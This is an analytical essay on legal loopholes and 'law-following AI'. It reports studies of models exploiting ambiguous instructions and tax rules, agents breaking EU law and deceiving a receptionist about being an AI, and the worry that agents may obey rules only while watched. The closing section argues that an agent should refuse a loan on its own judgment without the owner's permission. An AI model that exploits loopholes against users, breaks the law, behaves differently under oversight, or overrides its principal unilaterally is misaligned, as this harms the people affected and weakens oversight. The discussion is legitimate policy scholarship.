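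A later amendment is also imperfect evidence of what the original rule was for. Legislators may close a gap because a company has defeated their purpose, or because they have changed their minds. An airline that bans a cheap way of combining tickets is protecting its revenue, and a passenger who combined tickets that way before the ban may have wronged nobody. Both cases can count as loopholes in SocioHack, but the complaint against the company applies only to someone who defeats a purpose that others were entitled to rely on.

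At least one of the settings, base erosion and profit shifting (the official name for schemes like the company's), involves moving something between jurisdictions. In that setting, the trained model found 80 per cent of the loopholes that reformers later closed. But such strategies were a small part of the whole. Across the historical settings, an AI judge labelled 38 of the trained model's strategies "jurisdictional arbitrage" and 584 as ways of getting around numerical thresholds. We can also learn little from profit shifting about genuine exits such as the founder's.

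### Can a model tell what the other side meant?

*Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* (Murthy, Parece et al., 2023) points out that people who exploit a loophole understand what the other person intended. For example, a child who is told to "put some toys away" and puts away exactly one has usually understood the request. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested whether the same is true of language models.

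In one experiment, researchers told a model to keep as many gold rings as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some gold rings". Meta's Llama 3.1 70B handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials of this kind. It did so even when it had 10,000 of them, and whether they were valuable or nearly worthless. The researchers separately asked the models whether such a user wanted one object or more than one. All the larger models answered correctly every time, including those that gave away only one, so misunderstanding can't explain what they did.

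Not every model exploited the word "some". Qwen models, for example, generally gave away more than one object. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

Another experiment used ambiguous tax laws. Suppose a law sets a 30 per cent rate for anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and a 10 per cent rate for everyone else. An unmarried donor in New York owes 30 per cent if the donation is enough by itself, but 10 per cent if the higher rate applies only to Texans. The researchers told each model to minimise the client's tax, then repeated each case with the two rates swapped. A model that always read the sentence the same way would get the client the lower rate in only one of the two cases. Qwen 2.5 72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to change their reading to suit the client.

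This is close to what Lane Thomas did when he picked the meaning of "registration" that spared him tax on his motorhome. But the experiment is weaker evidence about purpose than the one with the rings. The researchers report that the models correctly predicted what the other side wanted with the rings and in a similar card game, but don't claim this for the tax laws. The purpose of an invented law about married Texans is also hard to determine. A real legislature that gives donors a tax break wants them to pay less, so we can't assume that the higher bill is always intended.

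In all these tests, the researchers gave the model a goal that conflicted with what the user or the government wanted. A model that hands over one ring is also following an instruction to keep the rest. If a human assistant did this on an employer's orders, we would blame the employer at least as much as the assistant.

### Finding tax loopholes before companies use them

Legislators can use the same abilities to find loopholes and close them. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built a prototype for this purpose. They tested it on the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. The scheme was a more elaborate version of the company's paper exit, with patent fees passing through subsidiaries in several countries.

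In the prototype, a language model only translates tax rules from ordinary language into formal language. A conventional search program then generates thousands of ways to arrange a group of subsidiaries across the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland and Bermuda, and calculates each arrangement's profit after tax and set-up costs. The researchers compare arrangements that do the same business in the same countries. If the law taxed such arrangements alike, their profits would be nearly equal.

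The profits differed widely and fell into distinct groups. To find out why, the researchers checked which legal provisions the most profitable arrangements used unusually often. They found two provisions of Dutch tax law on dealings with low-tax places such as Bermuda. These provisions correspond to the Dutch part of the real scheme.

This method suits paper exits because it looks for differences in tax between businesses that differ only in legal form. It wouldn't flag a founder who has really left, since a person living abroad is not in the same economic position as one living at home. A difference in tax isn't always a mistake. Parliament may have meant to favour one legal form, so somebody still has to find out what the rule was for.

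So far the prototype has found only a famous scheme among a few laws its makers selected, and it may not do as well at finding new ones. Companies could also use a better version, and Fratrič and colleagues hope that AI will make tax planning available to more people. A company can start using a loophole within weeks of finding it, while parliament may need a year to change the law. Liu and colleagues' suggestion that regulators test bills before enacting them is therefore attractive, provided that experts check the results.

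Such testing would also make a law's purpose easier to establish. If a finance ministry's software found that a draft bill allowed the company's scheme, and the minister reported this to parliament, nobody could later dispute that parliament knew.

### Agents that break the rules outright

A system that exploits a loophole still follows the rule's wording, but many AI systems don't reliably do even that. The Aithos Foundation, which researches AI decision-making, tested language models as agents in simulated businesses where they could send emails, manage customer records and make phone calls. Each agent received an instruction that would be ordinary elsewhere but broke EU law in that situation. In one case, an executive asked the agent to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it was an AI.

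According to *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026), the foundation's account of the results, agents acted lawfully in 31 per cent of runs on average. The foundation then told them which jurisdiction they were in, instructed them to follow EU law, and gave them the text of the law with examples of the specific breaches to avoid. Average compliance rose to 44 per cent, and the best model reached about 70 per cent.

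The post's title is somewhat misleading because, as one reader commented, the business that tells the agent to obey the law also tells it to do the illegal thing. The test measures which of two conflicting instructions an agent follows rather than how often agents break the law in ordinary work. Another reader replied that such conflicts are realistic, because a firm's legal department may write one instruction and its marketing department the other.

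How often an agent breaks rules also seems to depend heavily on its developer. Claude Opus 4.8 broke its own developer's usage policy in 2 per cent of runs, compared with 79 per cent for Grok 4.3, though AI judges produced these figures and nobody corrected them by hand. Proposals for law-following AI depend on agents that refuse illegal requests from their employer. That is still an assumption, because even the best agent in the foundation's test of EU law failed to refuse in about three runs out of ten.

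Critics of the foundation's earlier tests asked why an agent should follow EU law if nobody has told it to. The post replies that some of this law applies outside the EU. The EU's data protection law, for example, can bind an American company that handles a European resident's data. A company that runs its agent from abroad to escape a rule may therefore still be bound by it.

### What an agent does and what it owes

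Suppose the company gives an AI agent its accounts and asks for the lowest lawful tax bill. Going by SocioHack, the agent might well suggest moving the patents abroad and see nothing wrong with it. It might also be able to explain what parliament meant the deduction to achieve, judging by Choi and colleagues. Both are predictions about whether a system will follow a rule's wording against its purpose. They don't establish whether the agent has any obligation to respect that purpose, just as a survey of what tax advisers recommend wouldn't establish whether their clients may follow the advice.

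Better behaviour wouldn't answer that question either. An agent trained to serve the purpose of every tax law it reads would never suggest the paper exit. But if it took the purpose of an income tax to be raising as much money as possible, it might also refuse to help a nurse find a job in a country with lower taxes. The nurse would wrong nobody by going, yet the refusal would count as a success on a test of how well agents serve the purposes of rules.

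## Whether an AI agent bound by side constraints owes loyalty to the rules it escapes

Suppose an AI agent runs a small lender in a state that caps interest at 36 per cent a year. The lender has 10,000 customers, who each borrow 1,000 for a year. The owner told the agent to raise profits by any lawful means. The agent's developers built it to respect side constraints, so it won't steal, deceive anyone or break a promise to reach that goal.

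The agent notices that the cap binds only lenders licensed by the state. It gets a licence in a country with no cap, gives up the old one, and offers the same customers their next loans at 60 per cent. Each customer now pays 600 in interest instead of 360, so together they pay 2.4 million more. The loan agreement plainly states the rate and the foreign licence, and every court concerned would uphold it.

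Human bankers have done much the same. In 1978 the US Supreme Court let a Nebraska bank charge credit card customers in Minnesota the higher interest rate that Nebraska allowed. A few years later Citibank moved its card business to South Dakota, which had abolished its own limits on rates. Citibank at least took some jobs there, whereas the agent moves only the licence, which makes its move a paper exit.

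### Which grounds reach the agent

Two of the possible grounds for a complaint apply only to citizens. An AI agent has no compatriots or vote, and nobody owes it equal concern in Dworkin's sense, so it has no duties of membership and none of the duties of justice that hold only between compatriots. Its owner may have both. If she lives in the state and owes something to its poorer residents, she can't escape that duty by having software raise their interest payments for her. A foreign owner would owe them nothing on these grounds, and neither would an agent acting for him.

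Duties of consent and fair play can bind only someone who can make agreements or benefit from other people's efforts. The lender can do both. If it promised the regulator, in return for its first licence, never to charge residents more than 36 per cent, the agent has to keep that promise, just as a newly hired manager would. The lender also still uses the state's courts to collect its debts, which gives rivals who stay under the cap grounds for complaint. The agent itself has received nothing from those rivals. Other people's work supplies it with electricity, but that benefits the agent only if it has interests of its own.

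The constraint against harm needs no such tie, so if an AI agent can have duties at all, it has this one.

Whether the new loans harm anyone again depends on what they are compared with. Each customer is 240 worse off than under last year's terms. But the lender doesn't owe anyone another loan, and if it had closed, some customers would have found no credit. A plumber who borrows 1,000 to repair his work van may be better off paying 60 per cent interest than losing a month's work.

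Suppose the agent can predict from its records that 500 of the 10,000 borrowers could repay 1,360 but not 1,600, and that they will lose a car or fall behind on the rent. They would be better off with no loan. Their consent to the terms counts for less if the agent withholds this prediction from them, although consent often removes a complaint about harm, as it does between boxers. An agent with a constraint against harm should therefore not lend to these 500 at 60 per cent. The other 9,500 still pay 2.28 million more in total, but if they are wronged, it must be for another reason.

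That reason might be the purpose of the cap. Legislators wanted to protect people who borrow in the state, and the customers are still there. Kant thought that moral law binds all rational beings, not only humans, so Lenz's Kantian test for people who exploit the wording of laws would also cover an AI agent if it is rational in Kant's sense.

The lender does badly on that test. If a country offered paper residence to anyone in debt and cancelled its residents' debts after a month, and all 10,000 borrowers lawfully signed up, the lender would lose 10 million in principal. Its plan works only because its borrowers don't change jurisdiction to avoid the law on debt, as it does to avoid the law on interest.

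The agent has a partial defence. It hides nothing, so the state can object or change the law. Katz's challenge also applies, so critics have to show that somebody was entitled to rely on the cap's purpose. It isn't enough that the borrowers pay as much as they would to a lender who broke the cap. Rivals who kept to the cap in good faith have some claim of this kind, but it is against the lender and applies to the agent only because the agent acts for the lender.

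### Many copies of one agent

A human lender who applies Kant's test only imagines a world in which everyone acts on the same principle. But a developer can sell one AI model to many firms, and copies with the same goal and facts will tend to find the same plan. If this model runs 300 lenders of the same size, its policy on licences determines what all of them do, and borrowers pay 720 million more a year.

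That is closer to a universal law than any one person's decision is, but it isn't literally one, because Kant's law would also cover borrowers, judges and every other lender. Whether a principle passes his test also doesn't depend on how many copies exist.

Copying matters more for the excuse that one departure makes no difference. A single lender can say that its customers are free to borrow elsewhere at 36 per cent. If 300 lenders leave together, customers may find few left under the cap. Each owner can still say that she decided about only one lender, but the developer can't, because its choices in training the model affected all 300.

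The law may also have to decide whether the copies are one actor. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, suggests that courts may need new doctrines for deciding when several instances of a model count as identical. He expects that agents may soon be able to copy themselves and predict their copies' thoughts almost perfectly. If 300 human managers agreed to raise their rates together, they would probably break competition law. Copies of one model could have the same effect on borrowers without exchanging a message.

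Copies of an agent could also distort its judgment of what is normal. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes a study of how language models judge negligence. Like human jurors, the models gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to what it cost or how well it worked. Such a model might judge it reasonable to switch licences because most lenders do, even when most of those lenders are running copies of the same model.

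### What an agent owes, and how people should build it

It is not obvious that an AI agent can owe anything. The law currently imposes duties on persons, so O'Keefe points out that saying AIs should follow it is a bit like saying cows should. He considers two solutions. Legislators could give AI agents legal duties, or people could say "the AI broke the law" as shorthand for "a human who did the same would have broken it." He prefers giving agents duties, partly because they may do things no human can, such as dealing with hundreds of people at once, and judges would struggle to imagine a human doing them.

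A legislature can create a legal duty by passing a law, but it can't make a machine morally responsible that way. On most accounts, an agent has moral duties only if it can recognise reasons and act on them. Most participants in the Cambridge workshop thought that if we attribute mental states to AI systems, we should choose the ones that best explain the systems' behaviour, though many remained sceptical about attributing any. By that standard, the lending agent probably intended to escape the cap, but it doesn't follow that anyone can blame it.

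If AI agents can't do wrong, then "the agent must not ruin its borrowers" is a claim about the people who built or deployed the agent. That claim can be just as strict, because an owner who may not ruin her borrowers may not set a machine to do it either.

What an agent owes doesn't settle how people should build it. A guard dog owes nothing to the postman, but its owner should still train it not to bite him. There might also be a real duty, perhaps a duty to serve the purposes of rules, that developers shouldn't build in because an agent that tried to follow it would often get it wrong.

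### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should be loyal to their principals, the people they act for, but refuse to do anything illegal for them. They describe obedience to the law as a side constraint on this loyalty. They contrast such agents with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its principal too much. A drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police has the same attitude.

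The idea has precedents. Under the law of agency, human agents have to obey instructions only when the instructions are lawful. States also build some lawfulness into companies by chartering them only for lawful purposes and barring people who have broken certain laws from running them.

O'Keefe and colleagues don't ask for perfect obedience to every law. They care more about murder than about jaywalking, and they are unsure which laws agents should have to follow beyond the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. Their case is firmest for agents that replace government officials, because various immunities make it hard to deter governments by suing them. They are unsure when the requirement should apply to private firms. A private lender's agent that broke an interest cap might therefore fall outside the proposal, both because the lender is private and because the cap may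 not be among the laws covered.

They are also thinking mainly of American law, and assume in their examples that everything happens within the United States. An agent that works across borders has to find out whose law applies. The lending agent changed which law applies by moving the licence. A law-following agent would refuse to charge 60 per cent under the old licence, but would have no legal reason to refuse under the new one, which permits that rate.

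They say little directly about lawful loopholes, but they want a way to tell whether an agent is trying in good faith to follow a reasonable reading of the law or only rationalising. One option they discuss is to have the agent predict how a court would rule, without counting on its own ability to bribe the judge or hide evidence.

Predicting how a court will rule and reading a law honestly can lead to different results. Lane Thomas won his case over the motorhome he registered in Montana, so an agent that correctly predicted the ruling would have helped him, while one that asked what Louisiana's legislators had meant by "registration" might have refused. Both methods lead to the same result for the lender, because the cap's wording is clear and the courts would uphold the new loans.

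The reasons for preferring law to other constraints also count against building agents with a general loyalty to the purposes behind laws. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate constraint than values that developers choose, because elected legislatures enact it, people largely agree on where to find it, and courts settle disputes about it. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse soldiers when asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, which raised widespread concern that AI products reflected their makers' politics. A developer is open to a similar charge if its agent refuses a lawful request because of the agent's own view of what a law was for. O'Keefe and colleagues do allow that agents may need other constraints too, and may do some moral reasoning of their own.

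Katalina Hernandez Delgado, in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), accepts the legal half of the proposal, since the law already recognises entities with only a few rights and duties. She is more doubtful about the engineering, because an agent might obey the law during testing and stop once people watch it less closely. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves say that current training methods give no strong guarantee of obedience. An agent that only seemed to obey might not seek a foreign licence at all, since it could stay at home, advertise 36 per cent, and hide the rest in fees.

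Some workshop participants objected that duties without rights would be unworkable. To decide fairly whether an agent broke the law, a court may need to let someone argue in the agent's defence and appeal. Others feared that talk of an AI's duties would draw attention away from its developers. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and principals should themselves have a duty to make sure their agents follow the law.

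### Obeying from fear and accepting a rule

An AI henchman resembles the "bad man" in an 1897 essay by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only because of what may happen to him if he breaks it. By contrast, people who take what Hart called the "internal point of view" accept a rule as a standard for guiding and judging conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues think developers can build agents that behave as if they accepted the law this way, whether or not a machine can really accept anything.

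Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, thinks AI agents may pose problems both for theories of law that rely on incentives and for theories that rely on accepting law as binding, because agents' abilities and incentives differ from people's. For example, an agent can't go to prison, and unless its developers give it something to lose, the only losses that can deter it are its principal's.

Kolt also describes several roles agents can have. They are subjects of law in practice, because what they do either complies with the law or breaks it. They are consumers of law when they use contracts, courts and other legal instruments to reach their goals. The lending agent has broken no law as a subject, but it gets around the cap as a consumer, by choosing between licences as it might choose between suppliers.

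An AI agent can accept a law as binding and still lawfully avoid being subject to it. A chess player who accepts the rules may still escape defeat by forcing a stalemate. Similarly, the agent can accept that lenders with a home licence must charge no more than 36 per cent, and then give up its licence. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the legal scholar Albert Alschuler, who thought that Holmes's view encourages people to see nothing wrong with loopholes. He may be right about the view's influence, but people who don't share it use loopholes too.

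The two attitudes would produce different behaviour if the state extended the cap to every loan made to a resident but had only two inspectors. A henchman would compare the likely fine with the 2.4 million, while an agent that treated the law as binding would cut its rate to 36 per cent on the day the law took effect.

AI companies' rules also say more about legality than about the purposes of laws. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, told models not to take illegal actions. They also told models to respect the spirit as well as the letter of instructions, but this applied to instructions from the people using the model, not from legislators. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, goes a little further. It asks Claude to behave like a conscientious professional, and it treats conscience as a backstop in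 case the letter of the law leaves room for something morally catastrophic. A 24-point rise in an interest rate falls well short of that. Neither company imposed a general duty to serve the purpose of every rule that a client might lawfully avoid.

### The case against loyalty to purposes

Legislators who set a cap at 36 per cent instead of 20 presumably wanted to protect borrowers from very expensive loans and to keep lenders lending to people with poor credit. If some of the lender's customers can't get a loan at 36 per cent, lending to them at 60 serves the second aim and defeats the first.

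Different legislatures can also have different aims. In 1980 Congress let more American banks charge out-of-state customers the interest rates allowed in the banks' home states. An agent that served the purpose of Minnesota's cap would then have worked against the purpose of a federal law. Participants in the Cambridge workshop asked, but didn't settle, whether a law-following AI should be "a textualist or a purposivist", meaning whether it should go by a law's words or its aims. They also left open how it should handle rules that divide money between consumers and companies, as an interest cap does.

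Some laws have purposes that deserve no loyalty. A state might forbid lenders to lend to a married woman without her husband's signature. A lender with a foreign licence could lawfully lend to her anyway, and most of us would be glad if it did. An agent that followed only the law's wording would make the loan, while one loyal to the law's purpose would refuse. Loyalty to purposes would therefore extend the reach of bad laws as well as good ones. Developers could tell the agent to serve only the purposes of just laws, but then it would have to decide which laws are just. O'Keefe and colleagues recommended law over values largely to avoid disputes of that kind.

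People are also entitled to plan their affairs. An agent that wouldn't help a nurse find a job in a lower-tax country might also refuse to tell a retired couple which of two towns on either side of a border would tax their pensions less. Rich clients could ask a human adviser instead, so the refusals would mostly affect people who can't afford one.

Such a duty would also give power to machines and their makers. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge might be able to change how every law-following agent interprets a law, and suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges should hear such disputes first. A developer that decides how its model interprets a law's purpose would have similar power over every client, with no panel to check it. The model's judgement may also be poor, as the SocioHack experiments suggest.

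People often dislike machines that enforce rules perfectly, even rules they support. Lawfare's report mentions a speed camera that Zurich removed after it had produced millions in fines. The report also warns that automation could lead to rarely enforced rules being applied more aggressively than legislators ever intended. An agent that enforced a law's purpose as well as its wording would go even further.

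But legislators rely on imperfect exploitation of loopholes as well as imperfect enforcement. They could tolerate a gap in the interest cap when using it took a lawyer six months and most lenders didn't bother. If an agent can do the work in an afternoon, the same gap may make the cap ineffective. Some human managers would also have been ashamed to send 10,000 customers the new terms. The workshop report counts personal morality among the restraints that an AI agent lacks unless someone builds it in. Developers who build agents to follow only the wording of the law therefore remove a protection that borrowers used to have. That is a good reason to build in something more than legality, though it needn't be a general loyalty to the law's purposes.

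### Disclosure, asking first, and refusing paper exits

One narrower duty is to ask the principal. The lender's owner told the agent to raise profits by any lawful means, and she may prefer not to know how. O'Keefe and colleagues quote Nils Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, who observe that people who delegate often name the result they want and deliberately ignore how the delegate gets it. This makes them feel less guilty and lets them blame the delegate if the harm comes to light.

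A duty to ask would make this harder. Before applying for the foreign licence, the agent would have to tell the owner that the plan would cost her customers 2.4 million and get around a law meant to protect them. If she approved, the agent would go ahead. The borrowers, a journalist or a legislator could then hold her responsible for the decision, though the duty wouldn't protect the borrowers directly. It would be a very small burden on other clients, such as the retired couple, who could answer in a moment. It would stop working if agents asked so often that people approved everything without reading it, so developers should probably limit it to plans that would leave other people much worse off.

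The agent also has a duty to disclose more to the borrowers. It has deceived nobody, but it hasn't told them that lenders with a home licence can't charge more than 36 per cent. If it told every customer this before they signed, and 3,000 of them found a loan elsewhere at the capped rate, those customers would save 720,000 in total. An owner who objected would have to justify running a business that depended on customers not knowing the law.

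The workshop's discussion of fiduciary duties, such as the loyalty a lawyer owes a client, supports a stronger duty. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that AI chatbots meet the usual conditions for owing such duties to their users. A customer who asks the lender's agent which loan would suit him is using it for advice, even though it works for the lender. If the agent owed him full loyalty, it would have to send him to a cheaper rival, and no lender would pay for an agent that did that. Some participants thought an AI system could owe duties to many people at once, perhaps even to the general public, and balance them, but that would restore much of the discretion that critics object to. Telling the customer about the cap gives him the fact he most needs and leaves the choice to him.

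It is harder to justify the agent telling the regulator on its own initiative, since an adviser normally keeps a client's lawful plans confidential. A state can solve this by requiring lenders to report when they move their licences but keep their customers. If legislators then left the gap open for years, the lender could fairly say that the legislators had accepted it.

Developers could also build agents to refuse paper exits and allow genuine ones. The agent would check whether the people a rule protects are still dealing with the same business in the same place. The lender's customers are, so the agent would refuse to move the licence. But it would help the lender open a branch abroad and charge borrowers there 60 per cent, and would help the founder emigrate and the couple choose a town. This takes much less guesswork than a duty to serve every law's purpose, because it is usually easier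 for an agent to check where the customers are than to find out what a legislature wanted.

But some exits that happen only on paper are harmless, and some are admirable. Many shipowners register their vessels abroad with their own governments' full knowledge. The lender that uses a foreign licence to lend to married women without their husbands' signatures has also left only on paper, since its customers haven't moved. Developers could exempt cases in which the state knowingly tolerates the practice, which would cover the ships. The exemption wouldn't help the women, because the legislators who required a husband's signature intended the requirement to apply to them. Neither where people live nor what legislators wanted can distinguish that law from a fair cap on interest.

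For this reason, it seems better for the agent to pause at a paper exit and ask than to refuse every time. An owner who wants to lend to the women can tell it to continue, but unfortunately an owner who wants the 2.4 million can too. To stop the second owner, the state can extend the cap to all loans to its residents, and a law-following agent will then refuse her.

The agent shouldn't wait for such a law, or for the owner's permission, before protecting the 500 customers it expects the new loans to ruin, because its duty to them never came from the cap. If its records showed that another borrower would lose his home over a loan at 36 per cent, it should refuse that loan too, even though the cap allows it.
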